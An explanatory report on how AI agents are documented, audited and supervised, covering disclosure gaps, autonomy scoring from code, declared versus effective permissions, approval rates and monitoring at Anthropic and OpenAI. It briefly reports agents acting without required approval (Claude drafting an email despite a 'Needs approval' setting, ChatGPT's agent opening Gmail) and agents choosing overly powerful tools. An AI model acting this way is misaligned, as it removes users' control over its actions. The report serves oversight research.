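HubSpot's own product card, *Breeze Agents*, describes 14 agents and lists the same three security frameworks for each. An agent that writes social media posts and one that resolves support requests therefore have identical entries for "security controls", and neither has a test result. Staufer and colleagues record that the firm PacketLabs did a penetration test but that HubSpot gave no method or results. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports that the test found prompt injection had not been fully fixed. A buyer who knew only that Breeze had been tested might have counted that in its favour.

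### Who can test the whole agent

OpenAI makes the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and runs the virtual computer it works on. Few developers have that much control. Almost all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their developers buy access to another company's model. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the templates and tools, and the business customer decides what the agent can access and what triggers it.

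Suppose the online shop had built its refund agent this way. The model maker may have tested whether the model resists hidden instructions without knowing that it would be given a refund tool. The agent's developer may have tested that tool on sample orders without knowing that the shop would turn off approval for refunds below €50. The shop knows its own settings but cannot inspect the model. If a customer's message tricks the agent into paying a false claim, each of the three can blame something another controlled, and perhaps none of them tested the model, tool and settings together.

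Developers often leave safeguards to the deployer too. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer optional guardrails but little information on built-in protections. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents have documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandbox. Enterprise platforms also generally rely on the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance. They also see an advantage in agents depending on so few models, because evaluators can concentrate on those. Testing the models would help with weaknesses common to every product built on them, but it cannot show whether a particular shop's refund limit works.

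### The charge of "safety-washing"

Staufer and colleagues say the pattern suggests "a weaker form" of safety-washing, in which companies publish general safety principles but selectively release the evidence needed to assess risk. They don't accuse any company of inventing a test. Developers cite a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for half of the agents, but have published internal safety results for only five. That gap is good support for the charge. Security certificates such as SOC 2 are common, but they mostly concern how a company protects data, so an agent running on a certified platform could still pay refunds to the wrong people.

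Most developers publish few test results on either capability or safety. Developers have published capability benchmarks for only nine of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for five. In the Cambridge release, Staufer says that developers are "much more forthcoming" about capabilities than about safety. They do describe features at length, but the difference in published test results is smaller than that phrase suggests.

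Developers may also withhold information for reasons other than wanting to look safe. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) cites interviews with people who write AI documentation, whose decisions about what to disclose reflected technical limits and worries about competitors, lawsuits and reputation. Publishing a failure rate gives critics a number to quote, so it is much riskier than publishing a list of principles. These reasons explain why developers withhold information but don't excuse it, and buyers are equally uninformed whatever the reason.

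Even if developers published more, vague claims would still be hard to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the danger of humanity losing control of AI, but a claim that uses a phrase like "actions of consequence" is hard to check for the same reason.

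### What an empty or a filled field proves

The annotators marked a field "None found" when they found nothing public, and "None" when they had confirmed that a safeguard was absent. A company may keep its test results private, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the team covered. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the developers of the others may not document their compliance publicly. The four agents with no documented way to stop them may still have one that users can find on the screen.

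A filled field in the Index does not prove that a safeguard works. The entries average 14 words and mostly report what a company says about its product. "User approval required" could describe a gate that blocks every payment or one that the agent can get around, and both would be recorded the same way because nobody tested whether a payment could go through without approval. Buyers can most reliably use the Index to decide what to ask for. If the entry for internal safety results is empty, a buyer can ask the vendor to provide the results or confirm that there are none.

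### Changes since December 2025

In mid-2026 the Index's website still carried the 2025 edition, with a form for corrections. An earlier edition covered 67 agents in less depth. The 2025 edition kept only nine of the earlier fields unchanged, so comparing the two does not show whether developers have become more open about their agents.

OpenAI's help page now says that ChatGPT agent "is no longer available" and sends users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work, though further down it still says that agent mode is "currently available" on paid plans. One of the few agent-specific system cards therefore describes a product that customers can no longer use, and its results may not apply to the replacement. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether anyone can reliably connect such documents to a deployed system's behaviour as it changes.

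Counts of what developers publish about models, rather than agents, are no more encouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training data and computing power. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, reports that average transparency on the Index has fallen. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (October 2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that the reviewers could match to the model, and nine of those had it by launch. Both the Index and the review cover only what companies publish, so the companies may have run tests that they did not disclose.

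A tracker launched in December 2026 tests models' behaviour directly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely leading models act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Such tests can expose a model that misbehaves despite its developer's reassuring documents, but the same model may be safer or more dangerous depending on the tools and permissions a deployer gives it.

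## Inspecting an agent's code and permissions

An auditor who can read a deployed agent's code, settings and passwords learns a good deal about it before it does anything. A product page is less specific because it describes every copy of the agent.

The code of a hypothetical agent that pays a small company's invoices lists the tools the model can call, here one that reads the mailbox and one that sends bank transfers. Its configuration contains the keys and passwords each tool uses to log in. If the code contains an approval gate, an auditor can check that it comes before the transfer. The auditor can also see which events the program logs and what ends a run, which might be a step limit, a timeout, or only the model's own decision that it has finished.

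### Scoring autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reading into a scoring method, which they worked out for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The method scores two attributes of impact (what the agent can affect) and three of oversight (how people direct and monitor it).

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
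|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container, which keeps the agent from directly altering the machine it runs on | Both the internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | Flexible, without a limit |
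| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults a person | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults a person |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most of the scores come from looking up one or two settings. The human-in-the-loop score comes from `human_input_mode`, which a developer sets to "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and reached a consensus. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the local machine, and seven never consulted a person. All ten at least kept logs, perhaps because they were open-source products aimed at developers. The sample is too small and too selective to show how common any of this is. Some of the applications, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build their own agents, so their scores reflect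 what the platform permits.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that developers mostly kept the framework's default settings. If so, whoever chooses the defaults would have a lot of influence over safety. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the seven unconstrained environments, because AutoGen runs code in a container by default. They do name one application, Composio, that consistently overrode this default.

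The raters' agreement varied a lot by attribute. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions. Rating what an agent can do is harder than a buyer might expect, because developers add their own tools and other frameworks, and a rater has to find them all. The human in the loop was also hard to score consistently. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that involved a person and others that never did. The scoring key puts such mixed cases in the middle, but the raters' consensus placed Dream Team at the higher end and GraphRAG at the lower.

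### An invoice agent with and without approval

Suppose a developer builds the invoice agent in AutoGen and sets it to consult a clerk at every step. The developer later changes `human_input_mode` from "always" to "never" and leaves everything else alone. The scoring key gives these results:

| Attribute | Setting | Approval required | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Two ready-made tools, code execution off | Middle | Middle |
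| Environment | Container on, no browser | Lower | Lower |
| Orchestration | At most ten automatic replies in a row | Middle | Middle |
| Human in the loop | "Always", then "never" | Lower | Higher |
| Observability | Logs, no dashboard | Middle | Middle |

Only one attribute's score changes. Both impact scores stay the same because the agent still has the same payment tool and bank account. But if the model misreads an account number, the first version shows the mistake to a clerk, while the second sends the money. On Feng and colleagues' scale, with the clerk as the user, the agent moves from L4 to L5. The five separate scores are more useful to an auditor here than a single total, which would barely change.

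The example also shows some weaknesses in the key. The agent's environment counts as "lower" even though the agent can empty the company's account, and the scores would be the same if the agent could pay only €50. The key also has no obvious place for a rule that a clerk must approve payments above €500. Cihon and colleagues raise a similar problem when they ask whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

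The setting can suggest more or less human control than there is. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may continue without human input after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. A person may still approve every payment made by an agent set to "never" if the developer built an approval step into the payment tool, or if the bank requires a second signature. The auditor therefore has to read the payment tool and the bank's rules as well as the setting.

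### Scanners since 2025

The ten applications were a pilot, which Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend to all open-source AutoGen applications, with AI doing the grading. Later tools have mostly looked for security flaws instead of scoring autonomy, but they automatically analyze the same parts of an agent.

In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) present a free scanner that checks tool code for flaws and looks for exposed passwords and configuration files that grant overly broad permissions. On a test set they built, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10. It scanned 22,000 lines in under a second, so a developer can run it after every change. It does not follow data from one function into another, so it could miss a case where text from an invoice passes through two functions and ends up in a dangerous command.

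An auditor who finds a turn limit in an agent's code can still be wrong about what stops the agent. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent repositories for loops that can repeat costly steps without an effective bound. Their scanner flagged 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as each response contained a web search request. Popular frameworks offer a maximum number of turns, but some developers leave it out or put it where it does not cover the loop.

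Approval gates have the same problem. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, read the files of 157 open-source agent projects. In 148 of them the model could run commands on the computer, and 137 of those had some approval or authorisation control. This figure isn't directly comparable with the seven in ten that never consult a person, because the category is broad enough to include login checks and the study recorded only whether a control existed, not whether it worked. The study also found that projects often apply controls unevenly across routes to the same action. If the invoice agent needs approval to use its payment tool but can also run commands, it might use a command to make the payment without the clerk's approval.

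Stein (2026), one of the method's originators, has since surveyed tools on a much larger scale. *How are AI agents used?* classifies 177,436 public tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as estimated from downloads. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools. The trend shows that agents can affect more, but a person may be approving each step.

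### Declared and effective permission

An agent's declared permissions are those written in its prompt, a policy or a settings page, while its effective permissions are those its credentials allow. Suppose the invoice agent's prompt includes instructions to pay only known suppliers and never more than €1,000. If its bank key permits transfers of any size to anyone, the effective limit is the account balance.

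Software enforces some approval gates, but others exist only as written instructions. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, found that about one in seventeen shared instruction files for agents contains a line that loosens oversight.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared settings with behaviour in five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude offers a "Needs approval" setting for each tool. With that setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without approval, which ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required. OpenAI had promised that the agent would ask before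 "actions of consequence", which apparently did not include opening a mailbox.

A tool's description is also a declaration of what the tool does. The model chooses tools by their descriptions and never sees their code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most often the description listed features the code lacked, which makes a tool unreliable but gives the agent no hidden power. A mismatch is dangerous when the code does something the description omits, such as uploading a search query to an outside server.

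Several checks can reveal a difference between declared and effective permission:

- Look up the scope of each credential at the service that issued it, because the agent's own files may contain only the key. For the invoice agent, this means asking the bank which payees and amounts the key covers.
- Compare the access granted with the access used. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, records when an account last used each service so that administrators can remove what it doesn't need.
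- Compare the access granted with what the code requires. *PrivLess*, a tool for ordinary cloud programs, does this. With it, *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that 18.8% of the applications examined could raise their own privileges without needing to.
- Read each tool's code beside its description.
- Try a forbidden action with the agent's credential in a test account, leaving the model out. If a transfer of €1,001 goes through, the €1,000 limit exists only in the prompt.

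The first check can take longer than expected. Compass Security (2026) examined Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own accounts, and found that permissions may belong to a template, be inherited from it, or belong to the individual agent. Microsoft blocks many powerful administrator roles for agents in Entra. But Compass Security encountered no such restriction on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where an administrator can make an agent an "Owner". An auditor who had read only about the Entra restriction might wrongly assume that it also applied in Azure.

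Comparing the access an agent has with the access it uses usually reveals many permissions that could be removed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are legitimate, such as one for corrections at the end of the financial year. Agents may also use access they don't need. The same paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases. Usage records from such an agent would make the more powerful tool look necessary.

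An auditor who approves permissions one at a time can also miss what they allow together. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, describe an agent with two harmless-looking tools. One fetches news and stores its access key in shared memory, and the other sends the contents of that memory, including the key, to a server for user preferences. Their scanner finds such chains by following data across a whole agent. In 43 real agents, it found 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials. The team confirmed all 123 by hand and built working attacks for ten of the scanner's more serious findings. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no direct access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. An invoice agent has similar power if it cannot send money but can add names to the list of approved suppliers.

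### Access to the code and changes after the audit

Code inspection requires few resources because nobody has to run the agent, build a test environment or risk a real payment. An auditor can repeat the inspection on every version and apply the same scoring key to hundreds of agents.

The code is often hard to get. Michael and Roesner could not examine the internal rules of any of their five agents because all were closed-source, and most buyers are in the same position. Permissions are easier to inspect because the deployer usually issues the credentials and can look up their scope without the vendor's help. The evidence may still be spread across several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns developers to limit permissions to the current task, deployers to set approval gates, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments.

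An audit also goes out of date as soon as someone edits a setting. A one-word change removed the invoice agent's approval gate. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a machine-readable record of an agent's autonomy level, tools, credential scope, approval gates, emergency stop and logs, so that software can compare one version of the record with the next. They made 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, and their software identified all of them. But the record contains only declared permissions, so the software would miss the change if an employee widened the key's scope at the bank without updating the record.

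Even an auditor with full access to the repository cannot inspect all the code an agent may depend on. Santra and colleagues exclude code that modifies itself after deployment and remote services whose code they cannot see. Their scanner marks whatever it cannot resolve as "unknown" instead of safe, and human auditors could do the same. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) read the code and also monitor it running in a sandbox. This can expose behaviour that the code alone does not reveal, but it is more expensive than only reading the code.

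A harder limit is that even full access to the code doesn't show how people and models will behave. An auditor can confirm from the code that the invoice agent waits for the clerk, but not that the clerk opens the invoice before clicking "approve". The score is the same whether the clerk handles five invoices a day or four hundred. The auditor also can't tell from the code how often the model would try to pay a forged invoice. If the developer replaces the model with one that is easier to fool, all five scores stay the same.

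## Usage records and builders' own reports

An auditor who wants to know how often people turn off an agent's approval step needs usage records, the data a product collects about what its agents and users do. The companies that run the models hold most of these records, and outsiders usually see only the totals the companies publish. Surveys of agent builders cover a wider range of products but depend on what the builders know and are willing to report.

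### Anthropic's two sources

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed records. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources. The first is Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from the first request to the last. The second is its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The API traffic includes agents from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can study it only one tool call at a time because it cannot reliably link a customer's requests into a session.

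Suppose the online shop's refund agent ran on Claude. Anthropic could see the model call the refund tool, along with the shop's instructions and the conversation so far, but not whether a clerk later approved or refused the refund in the shop's payment system.

### Turn length and interruptions in Claude Code

A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. At its peak it was about 60 times the median, so a company could truthfully advertise very different turn lengths depending on which figure it chose.

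Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a faster model needs less time for the same unsupervised work, and an agent that splits a job among several helpers finishes even sooner.

Approval settings are a more direct measure of autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval of any action (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary.

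That is plausible, but the experienced users are an unusual group. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action.

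In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time, and because they already had enough help to continue alone 7% of the time. Anthropic lists five common reasons, and stopping Claude from doing something harmful is not among them, although some corrections may have prevented harm. A rising interruption rate therefore suggests that people are paying attention, but not that they would catch a dangerous command.

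Claude also stops itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A company that counts only interruptions would miss these stops, even though the user's answer may determine what the agent does next.

### Three intervention rates from the same sessions

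Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Suppose people interrupt 9% of turns, as the experienced users did, and each interruption is independent of the others. A vendor could then report an intervention rate of about 31% per session, 9% per turn or 0.9% per action for the same work. The definition of "task" therefore matters as much as the definitions of "person" and "steps in" did in Presto's case.

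The follow-up also measured who makes the decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per turn.

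Anthropic's study left out non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. Such use would include a script that starts Claude Code every night with nobody present, so the study probably omits much of the most autonomous use.

### What a model could tell from 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify them. It reports that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

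Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations, for privacy reasons, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent. In the shop, a model might mistake the customer's complaint for human involvement even if no employee ever sees the refund. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

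Usage records can also miss human review. Since the shop's clerk approves refunds out of Anthropic's sight, a refund that looks unsupervised may have been carefully reviewed. The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the traffic, but the total amount of human review could be higher. Similarly, if a contractor rewrites the agent's answers before customers see them, the work still appears in the provider's records as the agent's.

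Another weakness in the estimate of safeguards is that the model could misclassify a refund limit that exists only in the agent's instructions as a restricted permission. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A buyer who wants an agent for complex work would therefore overestimate human involvement by relying on the overall average.

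### Counting calls or counting deployments

Even if every classification were correct, the share of calls that are supervised can differ widely from the share of agents that are supervised. Suppose one company's programming agent makes 400 tool calls in a day, all supervised, and 100 small businesses each have an agent that makes one unsupervised call. People supervise 400 of the 500 calls, or 80%, but only one of the 101 agents, or about 1%.

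The bias could run the other way. If people supervised the 100 small agents but not the programming agent, they would supervise 20% of the calls but 99% of the deployments. Readers cannot correct the published share without knowing how calls and supervision are distributed among customers.

Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A programming agent may edit files hundreds of times while a programmer watches, and the programmer can usually undo the edits. A shop's refund agent might look up an order and pay the refund in two calls. The claim "most agent actions have a human involved" could therefore be true even if most refund agents run without review.

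The better count depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how many businesses use unsupervised agents needs a count of deployments. An insurer might prefer to weight each call by the money at stake, since one unreviewed transfer can cost more than a thousand file edits.

### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of prompts, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), a blog post that cites Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the prompts led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by setting up a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or by turning off all permission checks.

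By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Almost half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

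Users who approve 97% of prompts may be reading them carefully or approving out of habit. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a careful reader approves those and refuses the three dangerous ones, but someone who refuses three at random without reading any has the same approval rate. Anthropic suspects that many users approve reflexively, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rates for commands and plans should differ even among users who read everything. Distinguishing attention from habit requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who refuses it.

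The approval rate also covers only the prompts that appear. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 250 are in sessions with prompts turned off and another 500 match a rule that allows them without a prompt. The user sees prompts for the remaining 250 and refuses 3% of them, or seven or eight, which is less than 1% of the agent's actions.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared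 in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison has several weaknesses. It includes only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the first figure even if the reviewers were good. And if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, its share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

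Anthropic's new default will also reduce the manual approvals in later records, even if users trust the agent no more than before. An automated check may be useful, but it isn't an approval gate, and a deployer could truthfully say that every action passes a review when no person reviews any of them.

### What builders say about their agents

Usage records from one provider miss agents that run on other companies' models, and most of Anthropic's data concern programming. A survey can cover more providers and fields. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems in production or in a pilot, which came from finance, technology, corporate services and many other fields.

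Of the 60 systems for which builders answered the question, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the main sequence of work in advance. One team's agent handled insurance approvals by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment was medically necessary and identifying risks, in that order. The agent decided how to do each part but could not change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox and with strict checks on the results.

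The teams said they chose these limits to make their agents reliable. Some agents could only read data and write reports for engineers. Others proposed an action for an expert to carry out. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who could catch mistakes before customers saw them.

Builders also relied on people to judge whether the agents worked. Of the 31 who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% had experts, operators or users check the output, 52% had a language model judge it, and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

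"Fewer than ten steps" is ambiguous because a step could be a single tool call or a whole stage of the work. A customer-service agent that looks up an order, issues a refund and waits for the customer's next message has taken two steps before a person intervenes, but nobody approved the refund. The evaluation figure is also ambiguous, because an expert may check sample answers before launch and never look at the agent's work again. Neither figure shows how many systems require human approval before an agent acts.

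The samples are also small. Even if respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way for the 68% and about 15 for the 74%. The respondents were volunteers whom Pan and colleagues recruited at conferences on agents, in online courses and through professional networks, and they warn that the sample probably leans towards their own contacts. Companies' policies determined which teams could give interviews, and a team whose agent had caused an expensive accident would probably be less willing to discuss it.

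Self-report adds another bias. Builders know their systems' design better than any outsider, but they may describe how reviewers are supposed to work rather than how they actually work. The researchers promised confidentiality, which reduces the incentive to make an agent sound more autonomous or better supervised than it is, but also prevents anyone else from checking an answer against the product it describes.

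### Research tasks done without help

The laboratories have begun to measure how much of their own research is done by agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish work that researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%.

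These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they depend partly on which tasks those were. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of inference coding, the work on software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and one in five were a training-run check, the agents would complete about 36% overall. If half were, they would complete 52% without having improved at either kind. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better models and better delegation could both explain the rise.

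An earlier post from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows how much depends on the definition of success. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Tasks could count as successes even if a person had helped, and over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

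Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents and 20 have uncertain outcomes. Of the other 80, the agents succeed at 40, but people help with 22 of these. The success rate is 50% among tasks with a clear outcome. The agents succeed without help at 18 tasks, which is 22.5% of those with a clear outcome, or 18% of all 100. Anyone comparing figures from different months or companies has to know how each figure was calculated.

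The phrase "without anyone stepping in" also covers only the time between the request and the result. A researcher still picks the task and may spend an hour checking the answer. In September, OpenAI said people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

How closely people can supervise agents depends partly on how many they run. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Much of that activity may need no review, but a researcher could not closely watch every step at that ratio.

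### Who leads the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different measure for the company's own research. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the measure weights tasks by human working time.

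IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic assessed Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how employees did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned a level from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, Claude led the work under a person's supervision, and none of the work reached AL5. These levels come from the research group Epoch AI and do not match Feng and colleagues' scale, in which L4 means that the user approves particular actions.

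By Anthropic's own count, its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one action in 47,000 before it ran, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers, according to IT之家.

People in that process therefore review about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Employees also supervise the agents they start, so this isn't all the human oversight at Anthropic. But when a company says it monitors its agents, readers should ask how much of the monitoring people do. The low blocking rate is as ambiguous as the high approval rate, because it could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can check such figures.

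### Where records and surveys agree

Four of these figures are easy to confuse because each seems to measure how much agents do alone.

| Figure | Share of what | Who judged it | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% with a human involved, Anthropic | Tool calls through the API | A Claude model | Review work in the customer's own systems |
| 68% with about ten steps or fewer, Pan and colleagues | 60 systems in production or pilots | The builders | Anything from approving an action to sending the next message |
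| 46% completed without help, The Rundown AI on OpenAI | Delegated research tasks of two to four human hours | OpenAI | Choose the tasks and check the results |
| 26% led by Claude, Anthropic | The company's own AI research, weighted by human working time | Claude models | Set the task and supervise it |

In these sources, people usually decide what an agent should do, and most agents work for short stretches before a person is involved again. In Claude Code, a prompt led to about ten actions on average, and most of the surveyed builders reported ten steps or fewer. Fully autonomous agents that run for days without contact were unusual both in Claude Code and among the surveyed builders, at least until early 2026.

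This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both sources may overstate human oversight. Anthropic's classifier detected human involvement where there was none, and builders may have counted reviewers who checked little. The interactive sessions leave out scripts that run unattended, and the survey may have missed teams with poorly supervised agents.

Builders' reports also describe the limits designed into agents, and usage records show whether users keep them. The surveyed builders deliberately limited what their agents could do, while many Claude Code users removed limits that came with the product. A survey of Claude Code's designers in early 2026 could have correctly reported that the product asks for approval by default, but only the usage records show how many people had turned this off.

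### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, users and companies could make agents much more autonomous by changing their settings, without any new model.

Anthropic takes a comparison of usage with a capability test as one sign that practice lags behind ability, though it says the two numbers are not directly comparable. The evaluator METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the turn length is the time Claude took. If Claude does five hours of human work in 40 minutes, the records show a 40-minute turn, and there is no gap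 between practice and ability.

The 50% success rate is also too low for some uses. A programmer may accept it for a draft that automatic tests will check, but a shop would not accept an agent that got half its refunds wrong. A user who needs 95% reliability has good reason to delegate shorter tasks or watch longer ones. METR's measurements have become less certain. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

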